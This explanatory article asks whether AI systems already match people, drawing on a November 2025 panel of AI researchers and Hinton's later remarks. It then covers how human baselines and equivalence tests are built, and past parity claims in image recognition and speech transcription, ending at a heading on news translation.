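# Human-level AI: whether current systems already match people at some tasks, and what "human level" means

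## What have Hinton and others said about AI reaching human level?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a computer system that performs as well as people do. Some writers use the phrase for a single task, such as playing chess or translating a letter, and others use it for thinking in general. The general sense overlaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though researchers define it differently. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely used, leading researchers have publicly disagreed about whether AI has already reached human level, partly or fully.

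Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who spent about fifty years working on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. In May 2023 he left Google and began to warn about the dangers of AI. According to news coverage of a panel discussion in London, he and other AI pioneers think AI already equals or beats people in some areas.

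### The London panel of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 six winners of that year's Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering spoke at the Financial Times's Future of AI Summit. (UKTN (2025) lists a seventh laureate, the physicist John Hopfield, who was not on the panel.) Near the end the moderator, Madhumita Murgia, the newspaper's AI editor, asked for a quick round of answers. How many years would it take to build a machine with intelligence equivalent to a human's, "or even a clever animal like an octopus"? The Singju Post published a transcript, and the six replied in this order:

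- Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said it was "not going to be an event", because capabilities would grow bit by bit in various domains. He thought five to ten years might bring significant progress towards a new approach to AI, and that the whole thing would take longer than people think. Earlier in the discussion he had said that he did not believe large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would get to human-level intelligence, and that no robot was nearly as smart as a cat.
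- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the start-up World Labs, said that machines would overtake human intelligence in some parts and never resemble it in others. Some of the overtaking had already happened: how many people can recognise 22,000 objects, or translate a hundred languages? Aeroplanes fly, she said, but not the way birds do.
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said "we're already there", and that it didn't matter, because the question was by now a bit academic.
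- Hinton swapped the question for a narrower one. How long before a machine always wins a debate with you? "We're not there yet", he said, but he expected it within twenty years.
- Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, called it the wrong question. AI should do what people are bad at, such as sorting pictures into 22,000 categories or solving mathematical olympiad problems, and leave them to be creative and empathetic. He was not sure AI would ever manage those two.
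- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, disagreed with Dally. He saw no conceptual reason why machines could not one day do pretty much everything people do, though robots and spatial skills lagged. He pointed to six years of exponential growth in how far ahead AI systems can plan. If that trend continued, AI would reach roughly the level of an employee in about five years, but he noted that the data covered only one category of engineering tasks.

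The speaker labels in the transcript do not match this list. They attribute LeCun's and Li's answers to Bengio, and Bengio's answer to LeCun. Two press accounts of the Financial Times's own report settle who said what. PYMNTS's *AI Execs Say Tech Already Surpasses Humans in Some Ways* attributes the line about an event to LeCun. Pace, in *Artificial intelligence as human, experts*, credits Li with the 22,000 objects and Bengio with the "no reason" remark. The speaking order supports these attributions. The panel's opening round went from Bengio through Dally, Hinton, Huang and Li to LeCun, and with the press attributions the last round reverses that order. Nothing casts doubt on the label of Hinton's answer.

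The press summary was less precise than the experts' answers. According to PYMNTS, the experts said that AI was "already besting humans in a range of tasks", and Pace put "It is already here" in the headline. Li did say something similar, and Dally assumed it in his examples. Huang was the most direct, but he claimed only "enough general intelligence" to build many useful applications, which is a lower bar than equivalence with a person. LeCun and Bengio both placed human-level machines in the future. The closest thing to a joint statement came from Murgia, who closed with her own version of a consensus: "in some ways we think that future is here today", with no single moment of arrival.

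Neither press account quotes Hinton as saying that parts of AI have reached human level. The claim that he said this in London is therefore a summary of a panel he sat on, where his own words were "not there yet".

Hinton's "not yet" referred to a machine that never loses a debate, though, which is a very demanding test. Two equally good debaters should each win about half the time, so a machine at human level would lose often. One that never loses would be superhuman, meaning better than the best people at the task. Hinton didn't specify the opponent, the judge or the subjects. Researchers had by then run debates between language models and people, and the models won often but not always. So his "not yet" is compatible with AI that already debates as well as most people, and it applies only to debating.

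### Models, benchmarks and human baselines

Checking a remark like Li's takes three things: a system, a test and a measurement of people.

The system is usually a model, which in AI means a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, often called connection strengths or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, in which a computer repeatedly gives the model an example, compares its output with the right answer, and changes each number slightly to reduce the error. On the panel, Hinton described a tiny language model he built around 1984. He trained it to predict the next word, and in the process it learned to turn each word into a set of features that captured its meaning. He said today's large language models start from the same principle. Researchers had to wait forty years for enough computing power and data. Developers now also train the models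 to hold conversations and carry out tasks in many steps, which is why Bengio told the audience that "language model" was no longer the right name.

The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Li's number comes from ImageNet, a collection of 15 million labelled pictures in about 22,000 categories that she and her colleagues built over three years. Researchers can make a benchmark from such a collection by holding back some pictures, showing them to a model without their labels, and counting how many labels it gets right. Everyone who uses the same pictures and scoring rule can then compare results.

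To compare an AI system's score with human performance, researchers need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same test. They have to decide whom to test, since a botanist can name far more plants than a ten-year-old. They also have to decide how long people get and whether they may look things up. "Human level" then means performance equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated task under stated conditions.

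Li asked on stage how many people could recognise 22,000 objects. Someone replied that surely an adult could, and she answered that they couldn't at that granularity and fidelity. Both may have been right, since an adult may know that many things by sight and still fail to tell apart the dozens of dog breeds in a picture collection. The answer depends on the labels, and nobody in the room cited a measurement of human performance. The hundred languages are a safer example, because no plausible choice of people would change the result.

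### Hinton's view from 2023 to 2026

Hinton has made more specific statements outside the panel. The one closest to the claim in the headlines came in a BBC interview in May 2023, just after he left Google, which Fortune (2023) reported. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "eclipses a person in the amount of general knowledge it has" but was "not as good" at reasoning. Overall, he said, such systems were "not more intelligent than us, as far as I can tell", though he thought they soon might be.

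He also argued that month that digital systems might be better learners than brains. GPT-4 had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, far fewer than a brain, yet it knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, according to another Fortune article (2023). He suggested that perhaps it had a "much better learning algorithm". In a June 2025 podcast interview, also transcribed by The Singju Post, he called digital intelligence "far superior" to the biological kind because of how it shares knowledge. When one person tells another something, the listener's brain has to work out from the sentences how to adjust its own connections. Identical copies of a digital model can skip this slow step and exchange their connection strengths directly. This argument is about how much such systems could learn, and it does not establish how well any of them performs a given task today.

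In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton said that computers needed intuition to become good at chess, meaning the ability to look at a board and sense a good move as a grandmaster does. He said they are now better at this than grandmasters.

His reservation about reasoning weakened over time. At a conference in Toronto in June 2024, he said that AI had already passed the level of reasoning that many experts had expected of it by 2025, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *AI systems may make mistakes now but are quickly getting smarter* (2024). In December 2025, a few weeks after the London panel, he told CNN that AI was "already able to replace jobs in call centers" and that in 2026 it would become able to replace many others, as Fortune reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better* (2025). Job replacement is weaker evidence of human-level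 ability than it sounds, because a company may replace its staff with a system that does the work somewhat worse but costs much less.

By 2026 his forecasts had become broader and their timelines shorter. At the Sana AI Summit in New York in late May, he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within his lifetime, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). Hinton was 78, so he can hardly have meant a longer wait than the twenty years he had allowed in London. He was also now talking about intelligence in general, not only about debates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, summarized his message as machines "much smarter than us, and soon".

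The most concrete comparison with people, because it names both a task and a group of people, came in a podcast interview of 6 October 2026, which Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) describes at length. Hinton had returned to the wake-sleep algorithm, a way of training neural networks that he had worked on thirty years earlier, and he gave GPT a half-formed idea about it. The model identified a problem, proposed an experiment and ran it on a small dataset. It reported that the idea seemed to work but needed a larger dataset, and it produced the new result a few minutes later. Hinton likened this to having a very smart graduate student, except that a round of work with a student used to take a week. This is one user's impression of one project, and Hinton himself chose the problem and judged what the results meant. In the same interview he said that plumbing would remain a good trade for another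 ten years or so, because physical work in awkward places is much harder for machines than language and code.

A week later, the Guardian published an interview in which Hinton said "We're creating alien beings" and that people had "a couple of years to adapt" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He also responded to Huang, who had said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. The usual example is Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, but Huang was criticising his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. The two men disagree much more about danger than about present ability, though Huang had said "already there" in London and Hinton had said "not yet".

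In November 2026 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically everything, was closer than he had ever believed (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Kennedy (2026), who spoke to him that month, reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that he also thinks AI is close to developing its own next version without human help. Both statements are about future AI. When Hinton has said that AI already matches or surpasses people, he has meant specific abilities or jobs: general knowledge, judging a chess position, call-centre work and the work of a research student.

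### Three claims of different strength

People who say that AI has reached human level may mean any of three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The weakest claim is that AI does as well as people at one task or more. A single example is enough to prove it. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It relied largely on searching some 200 million positions a second, with little of the intuition that Hinton sees in later programs. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says people have "arguably" achieved a narrow kind of superhuman intelligence several times. The "arguably" is unnecessary for chess, because no grandmaster has won a match against the best programs for about twenty years. Li's answer in London and the press summary are both claims of this kind, so the summary is true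 but tells a reader little.

A stronger claim is that AI matches people at most tasks. Whether it does can depend on which tasks are listed and how they are counted. Translation among a hundred languages is one task, or 9,900 if each direction between two languages counts separately. Plumbing can be counted as one task or as a separate task for each kind of pipe. A list drawn from office work done at a screen will favour AI, unlike a list drawn from everything people do in a day. When Bengio forecast employee-level AI in about five years, he specified that he meant a single category of engineering tasks.

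The strongest claim is that AI has general intelligence, meaning that a single system can handle many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Counting tasks cannot establish this, because a thousand specialised programs might together cover most of a list while none could do a job outside its own specialty. Deep Blue, for example, could not have played draughts. Hinton's debate test, which he offered as one possible definition of AGI, is meant to measure this breadth through a single activity. A debate can be about anything, so a machine that always won would need to be good at a great deal.

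Experts disagree widely on this last claim. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs" (large language models) or by training on text alone. He thinks machines need to learn from the real world, so his new company trains models on video. Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put genuine human-level AGI five to ten years away. In the same year, four academics argued in Nature that it had already arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems with general intelligence. Johnson traces their question back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. LeCun and the four academics were judging much the same chatbots,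 but they disagree about how much a system must be able to do, and whether it must be able to act in the physical world, before the word "general" applies.

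## Human level compared with whom, and under what conditions?

Even a claim about a single task is incomplete unless it specifies the people and conditions used in the comparison. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition altogether. It calls the phrase "a sociological comparison" because people differ in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine abilities. That criticism is fair when the phrase is used on its own. Most of it doesn't apply to a claim about a stated group on a stated test, but the choice of group can still change whether a system counts as human level.

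### One score against five human baselines

A hypothetical AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a contract clause is enforceable and gets 85 right. The human scores in this table are also invented.

| People | Score | The AI's 85 is |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks), average | 62 | higher |
| Law graduates, average | 71 | higher |
| Five specialist lawyers, average | 83 | slightly higher |
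| Best of the five specialists | 93 | lower |
| Majority vote of the five specialists | 96 | lower |

All five comparisons are correct, so the system's makers and critics could each pick the one that suits their case. The last three rows come from the same five lawyers, who scored 74, 79, 82, 87 and 93. Their mean is 83 and their median, the middle score, is 82. The top score depends partly on how many lawyers took the test, because a larger group is more likely to include someone outstanding.

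The majority vote is more accurate than any individual because mistakes tend to cancel out. If five people each have an 83% chance of answering correctly and err independently, at least three of them will be right about 96% of the time. Real people often get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller. In this example, the system scores lower than the committee but higher than three of its five members.

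Published baselines mix these methods. In *SuperGLUE* (2019), which introduced ten language-understanding tasks, the researchers took a majority vote of five crowd workers on each question they tested. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the human score for another of the ten tasks, on the meanings of words in context, is an average of individual scores. A majority vote would probably have produced a higher human score on that task. In chess, the usual comparison is with the world champion.

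### What a claim has to specify

Readers can judge a claim of human-level performance only if it covers these points:

- The task, meaning the exact questions and the scoring rule, which should be the same for people and the system. On one SuperGLUE task people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the set that the systems had to answer, according to Declerck and colleagues.
- The reference population: who the test-takers were, how the researchers found them and how much they knew about the subject.
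- How the researchers combined people's scores, whether by mean, median, best person or vote.
- Time. For the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, researchers advised crowd workers to complete five questions in two minutes. A system that beats people working at that pace may not beat careful readers.
- Tools. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, note that if a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. People should have the same access.
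- The number of attempts. Someone with an even chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in five independent tries 97% of the time. If the system's score counts the best of five answers, people need five tries too.
- Pay and motivation. Crowd workers on one SuperGLUE task earned $3.60 an hour, and on others $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay helps explain why systems beat people by a wide margin on the first.
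- Cost, in money and computing time, for each answer. Two systems with equal scores are very different products if one costs a cent per question and the other $1,000.
- Statistical uncertainty, for the people's score and for the system's.

The question of tools is getting harder to settle because people increasingly work with AI. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object that comparing AI alone with people alone leaves out the two working together. They would keep standalone tests for basic screening and add tests of human–AI teams. People with an AI assistant are a legitimate comparison group, but their score should be labelled separately because it doesn't measure what people can do unaided.

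### How much the conditions matter

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, kept the questions fixed and varied only the viewing conditions. They took 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two answer options. People saw a picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted. Eighty milliseconds is long enough to get the gist but generally too short to move the eyes. The question came either before the picture or only after it.

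People who glimpsed a picture and then saw a question about it got 66.9% right, and seeing the question first raised this only to 68.7%. With unlimited viewing time, they got 75.8% right when the question came after the picture and 81.0% when it came first. Of the twenty AI models that answered the same questions, thirteen beat the people in the hardest condition, but only six beat the people in the easiest.

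The drop from thirteen models to six is an extreme case, because few researchers would choose an 80-millisecond glimpse as a fair baseline. A more worrying result is that people gained five points when they read the question before a long look at the picture. The order of question and picture is an ordinary design choice, and most benchmark reports don't mention it. Kang and colleagues recommend the easiest condition as the standard, since it best matches how researchers test models.

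The screens people use also affect the comparison. One of the ten benchmarks, V*, asks about small details in large pictures. Its published human score is about 99%, but participants in the new study never averaged above 61%, even with only two options. They could not zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models that read the picture and question together answered correctly, while no more than two of five people did in any condition. A model's lead on such questions may reflect the size of people's screens.

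### What a handful of test-takers can show

The five lawyers in the invented example are a small sample of all specialists, so their mean score may differ from the true mean. The standard error, which estimates the typical size of that difference, is the standard deviation of their scores (7.3 points) divided by the square root of five, or 3.3 points. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of their mean, from 74 to 92. (If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true mean.) The average specialist could therefore be much worse or much better than the AI system.

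The system's score of 85 is uncertain as well. If the 100 questions represent a larger class of contract questions, the system's true success rate on that class could plausibly be from about 78% to 92%. Narrowing that range would require testing more questions rather than more lawyers.

An ordinary significance test on these numbers finds no significant difference between the system and the specialists, but this does not establish parity. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result means only that the data contain no strong evidence of a difference. The two may be nearly equal, or the sample may be too small or too variable to tell, so a researcher could get this result by testing fewer people.

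To show equality, researchers first decide how large a difference would matter (the margin), then check whether the data rule out anything larger. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the system is worse than people by more than the margin, and the other that it is better by more than the margin. If the data reject both hypotheses, the system and people are equivalent for practical purposes. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

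This example assumes that a difference of up to three points does not matter and that the system's score of 85 is exact. With five lawyers, the 90% interval runs from 5 points worse than the specialists to 9 points better, so the system could be meaningfully worse, practically equivalent or meaningfully better. With 200 lawyers of the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 1 to 3 points better, just inside the margin. The system would then be practically equivalent to the average specialist, even though the data would also show a small, real lead. A claim that the system does at least as well as people is easier to support, because it only requires the lower end of the interval to be no more than three points worse.

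Whether an AI system counts as matching people depends on how large a difference the comparison allows, so researchers should choose and justify that margin before they see the results. AI evaluation has no conventional margin like the one in drug testing, where two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them, in measures such as the amount that reaches the blood, falls between 0.80 and 1.25.

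### How well researchers report human baselines

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues published *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency*, a review of 115 human baselines using a checklist drawn from measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, summarizes the faults found, including small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and missing measures of uncertainty.

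*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, repeats many of Wei's recommendations. Under the standard, researchers should ideally calculate beforehand how many participants they need and watch for bias in recruitment. They should give people enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard, and report the same statistics for people as for models. If they shorten the test to save money, they should say so.

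Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it. Only one report stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may still have been careful, as Kang and colleagues note, but readers cannot check. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) cites a claim of better-than-human image classification that rested on a single human annotator.

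AI companies' own reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and some details appeared in none of them.

Good baselines are expensive, which probably explains some of this. The STREAM standard's sample text describes an imaginary baseline in which 15 specialists with doctorates each work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, so their wages could reach $24,000 before bonuses. They average 62%, but even at that cost the 95% interval runs from 51.7% to 72.3%.

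### A sample of educated adults

Burnell and colleagues propose a default reference population for judging progress towards AGI. They would recruit a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education (a completed high school education in the United States). These people would take the same tests as the AI system, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. The system's result for each of ten cognitive abilities would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.

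Burnell and colleagues justify the education rule by saying that real-world work relies on knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education. The rule excludes children and adults with less schooling than it requires. Those adults are a minority in rich countries, where many of them are old, but a majority of adults in many poorer countries. Burnell and colleagues do not say whether the sample should represent one country or the world. Under this rule, a worldwide sample would heavily overrepresent richer countries.

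The rule sets a higher standard on tasks that schooling improves, so a system at the median of this sample would rank higher among all adults. The excluded adults also have skills of their own, such as farming without machinery or speaking languages that people rarely write down. They have probably written little of the text from which language models learn, so a system could match the educated sample and still do badly on tasks that need those skills.

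A representative sample of 1,000 adults also includes only ten people in the top 1% on any given ability, and few specialists in any one field. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability. If a system reached the 99th percentile in everything, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. Comparing a system with surgeons or research mathematicians therefore requires a separate baseline.

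### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues choose a much wider reference population, everyone alive. Nobody has given the same test to a representative sample of the whole world, so they use language models to estimate, in five steps, how such a sample would do.

1. They collect text-only test questions for which the share of people who answered correctly is public. The questions come from two international school tests, PISA and TIMSS; from ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests; from a reasoning test given to British adults in the UK Biobank health study; and from a benchmark called ReliabilityBench.
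2. A language model rates what each question demands on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more and follow published rubrics.
3. Language models estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. The prompt contains the question, its success rate and a description of the people who took the test. One PISA question, for example, asks for a man's walking speed, and 19% of the 15-year-olds got it right. The model has to adjust that figure for differences in age, health, schooling and language, and for how much people forget after leaving school.
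4. A formula turns the estimated share, p, into a difficulty level: L = −log_B(p), where B is the base of the logarithm.
5. The researchers compare these levels with the rubric ratings from the second step, to find the right base for each ability.

With B = 10, a tenth as many people can answer a question at each successive level. A question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. At level 5, one person in 100,000 succeeds, or roughly 80,000 people worldwide. The walking-speed question would be at about level 0.7 if the whole world did as well as the students. Researchers can then place any AI system or group of people on this scale, including groups far more able than average.

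The fifth step showed that the original rubrics were uneven. They assumed that each level up makes success ten times rarer, but the estimated factor was about 32 for volume (the amount of work in a task), about 5 for knowledge, and only about 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Taken literally, this means nearly a third of humanity can answer a level 5 spatial question, so level 5 in one ability is not comparable with level 5 in another. For questions about other people's minds, the line sloped the wrong way, probably because there were too few questions at the higher levels.

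Nobody can check the world estimates directly, so Romero and colleagues tested the models on a smaller problem with a known answer. They gave each model the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger people or the students of one country, and asked it to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the five models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and their correlations with the real rates were above 0.92. On TIMSS, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.71.

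On TIMSS, using the subgroup's own success rate without any adjustment gives an average error of about 13 points and a correlation of 0.83, so the models' adjustments appear to have added nothing. This comparison is rough, because the researchers averaged the two sets of figures differently. On ICAR, the unadjusted rates are off by about 7 points, and the models' adjustments reduced the error.

Romero and colleagues use AI models to estimate the human norm by which AI will then be judged, and they argue that this only looks circular. They compare it to taking the average human foot as a unit of length, then using that unit to measure feet and everything else. Their reply answers the charge of circularity because the method starts from real people's answers, unlike scales that researchers build from AI models' scores alone. But it does not show that the estimates for untested people are right.

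There is evidence that many of these estimates are wrong. Romero and colleagues grouped countries by how closely the models' TIMSS estimates followed the real results. In one cluster, made up mostly of Western and English-speaking countries such as the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In the other, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, which is no better than guessing. The researchers argue that the method therefore fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. The method is meant to estimate how humanity would do, but most people live outside the first cluster.

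The estimates also depend on which model produces them. For the ICAR questions, one model's world estimates differed from the test-takers' actual rates by 17 points on average, and another's by 34. If half the test-takers solve a question, a 17-point drop puts it at level 0.5 and a 34-point drop puts it at level 0.8. No existing measurement shows which is closer to the truth.

Even if human level were estimated perfectly for the whole world, it might be easier for AI to reach than the level of healthy, educated adults. According to the paper's ethics statement, this is because the world population includes babies and people whose abilities have declined with age. A system could pass the world level and still fall short of the sample that Burnell and colleagues propose.

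### When people wrote the answer key

All these methods need an answer key, and for many tasks the key is the answers human labellers gave. Declerck and colleagues found errors in several of these keys. In one example, a passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The key nevertheless lists "yes" as the correct answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, so a system that understands the passage and answers "no" is marked wrong.

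Errors in the answer key limit what a good system can score. If the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, a system that is always right scores 90, while one that repeats all the labellers' mistakes and makes no others scores 100. So a system can be better than the labellers without the score showing it. This problem does not arise in chess, where the result of the game settles who was better, or in mathematics when a computer can check the proof.

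*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) presents a way to test whether a system is more accurate than people, even when the only answer key is people's own imperfect labels. The method checks whether the lowest accuracy the system could have is above the highest accuracy people could have.

The method calculates an upper limit on human accuracy from how often labellers agree. Two labellers agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when both make the same mistake. If each is right with probability a, and one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, they agree at least a² of the time. Their accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their agreement rate. For example, labellers who agree on 81% of questions are right on at most 90%. For a larger group, the method uses the average agreement over all pairs.

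The lower limit on the system's accuracy comes from its score, which is how often it agrees with the answer key, usually a majority vote of the labellers. Where the key is wrong, the system gains an undeserved mark if it makes the same mistake and loses a deserved one if it gives the true answer. If it gives the true answer in these cases at least as often as it repeats the mistake, its real accuracy is at least as high as its score. When this lower limit is above the upper limit for people, the system is more accurate than the average labeller.

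Xu and colleagues applied this to older language systems. One task, SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average labeller could be right at most about 88% of the time, or 90% by a stricter formula, and the best system agreed with the answer key 91.9% of the time. They calculated a confidence above 99.9% that this system was better than the average labeller. The best system also did better at judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, but with a confidence of only 62%. No system passed at sorting the reviews into five grades.

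The calculation is sound if its assumptions hold, but its assumption about the system is doubtful for these tasks. Xu and colleagues checked the calculation on pictures of coloured shapes, where the systems had learned from computer-generated examples and the true answers were known. The language systems had learned from human labels, so they may have picked up the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. Agreement with the answer key would then overstate their accuracy. The researchers recommend collecting a small set of answers known to be correct, which would test the assumption directly.

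## Did earlier announcements of human parity hold up?

Between 2015 and 2021, researchers announced that AI had matched or beaten people at recognising objects in photographs, transcribing telephone calls, translating news and answering questions about a text. They often called this human parity, meaning that a system does as well as people on a particular benchmark. All four claims relied on weak measurements of human performance. Three later came true, at least in part, and the fourth is still unproven.

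### Recognising objects in photographs

The human score for photographs came from the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that used 1,000 of the 22,000 categories Li mentioned in London. A system got a picture right if any of its five guesses matched the label. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), two people took the same test after practising on a few hundred pictures. They needed the practice because the categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog.

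The first annotator, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, labelled 1,500 pictures and got 5.1% wrong. The second labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the Google system that won the 2014 contest, did slightly worse than Karpathy on the pictures he labelled. On the second annotator's pictures, it made 15 mistakes and the annotator made 31. Karpathy's 5.1% error rate became the standard figure for human performance.

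In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.9% on ImageNet and announced that it had surpassed human-level performance. Google reported 4.8% a few days later. Karpathy was tested on only 1,500 pictures, so his true error rate could have been anywhere from about 4% to 6%, and neither system had clearly beaten even him. A later Microsoft system clearly beat him in December, with an error rate of 3.6%.

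In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues published a much better comparison. The original answer key allowed one label per picture, although many pictures show several things. The researchers relabelled 20,000 pictures from the benchmark and found that roughly 20% had more than one valid label, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). They then tested five trained people, and experts reviewed both the people's and the models' answers. Only the newest models, from 2020, did as well as the best of the five. On the 590 categories of objects rather than living things, people were still about 4 percentage points ahead of the best model.

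Shankar's team also tested people and models on ImageNetV2, a new set of pictures that other researchers had collected using the original procedure. People did just as well on the new pictures, but every model did worse, and people's lead on objects grew to about 10 points. Measured against the best trained labeller, the 2015 announcement was therefore about five years early, and even in 2020 it was true only for the original pictures.

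*When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the mistakes that top models were still making in 2022. Nearly half were acceptable alternative labels, so the models were better than their scores suggested, but about 40% were errors that human reviewers readily spotted. Both figures come from a summary in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024).

The best systems now score so close to the maximum on the ImageNet benchmark that it no longer separates them. Researchers have moved on to harder tasks, such as answering questions about pictures. Most of the models that Kang and colleagues tested on this task did not beat people under the easiest viewing conditions.

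### Transcribing telephone calls

Researchers score transcripts by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared a Microsoft system with professional transcribers on two sets of recorded calls. The Switchboard calls are between strangers discussing an assigned topic, and the CallHome calls are between friends and relatives talking about whatever they like. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported very different results after IBM measured human error rates again.

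| | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The Switchboard test contains about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's lead of 0.1 points amounts to some 20 words.

Microsoft had added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription service without telling the workers that this was a test. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. IBM hired three transcribers with a good record on past projects, and a fourth checked their work. The three listened to each recording three or four times and spent 12 to 14 minutes on every minute of speech. After the check, even the least accurate of them made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers, with error rates of 5.6% on Switchboard and 7.8% on CallHome. Saon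 and colleagues attribute the large difference on CallHome to their best transcriber leaving out far fewer words.

Both are legitimate human baselines, but they support different claims. Microsoft's system had matched routine commercial transcription but not what a careful professional can do.

Switchboard was also an unusually easy test for a machine. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the recordings used to train the systems, some in as many as eight other conversations. Like the test calls, most of the training calls were between strangers. IBM's system made nearly twice as many errors on CallHome as on Switchboard, while its best human transcriber made about a third more.

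In August 2017 Microsoft reported that an improved system had a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber, so the 2016 claim was premature by less than a year on those calls. The claim was far from true on CallHome, where the 2016 system had an 11.0% error rate, compared with 6.8% for a careful person.

A good score on Switchboard doesn't guarantee accurate transcripts of other recordings. For a 2025 translation contest, the organisers transcribed short YouTube clips with Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model whose third large version came out in 2023. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Whisper sometimes invented text, and that for two target languages people corrected its mistakes by hand before translating. They also found that speech was the hardest kind of material to translate,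 probably because of transcription errors. The contest didn't compare Whisper with human transcribers, and Whisper was no longer new by then.

### Translating news

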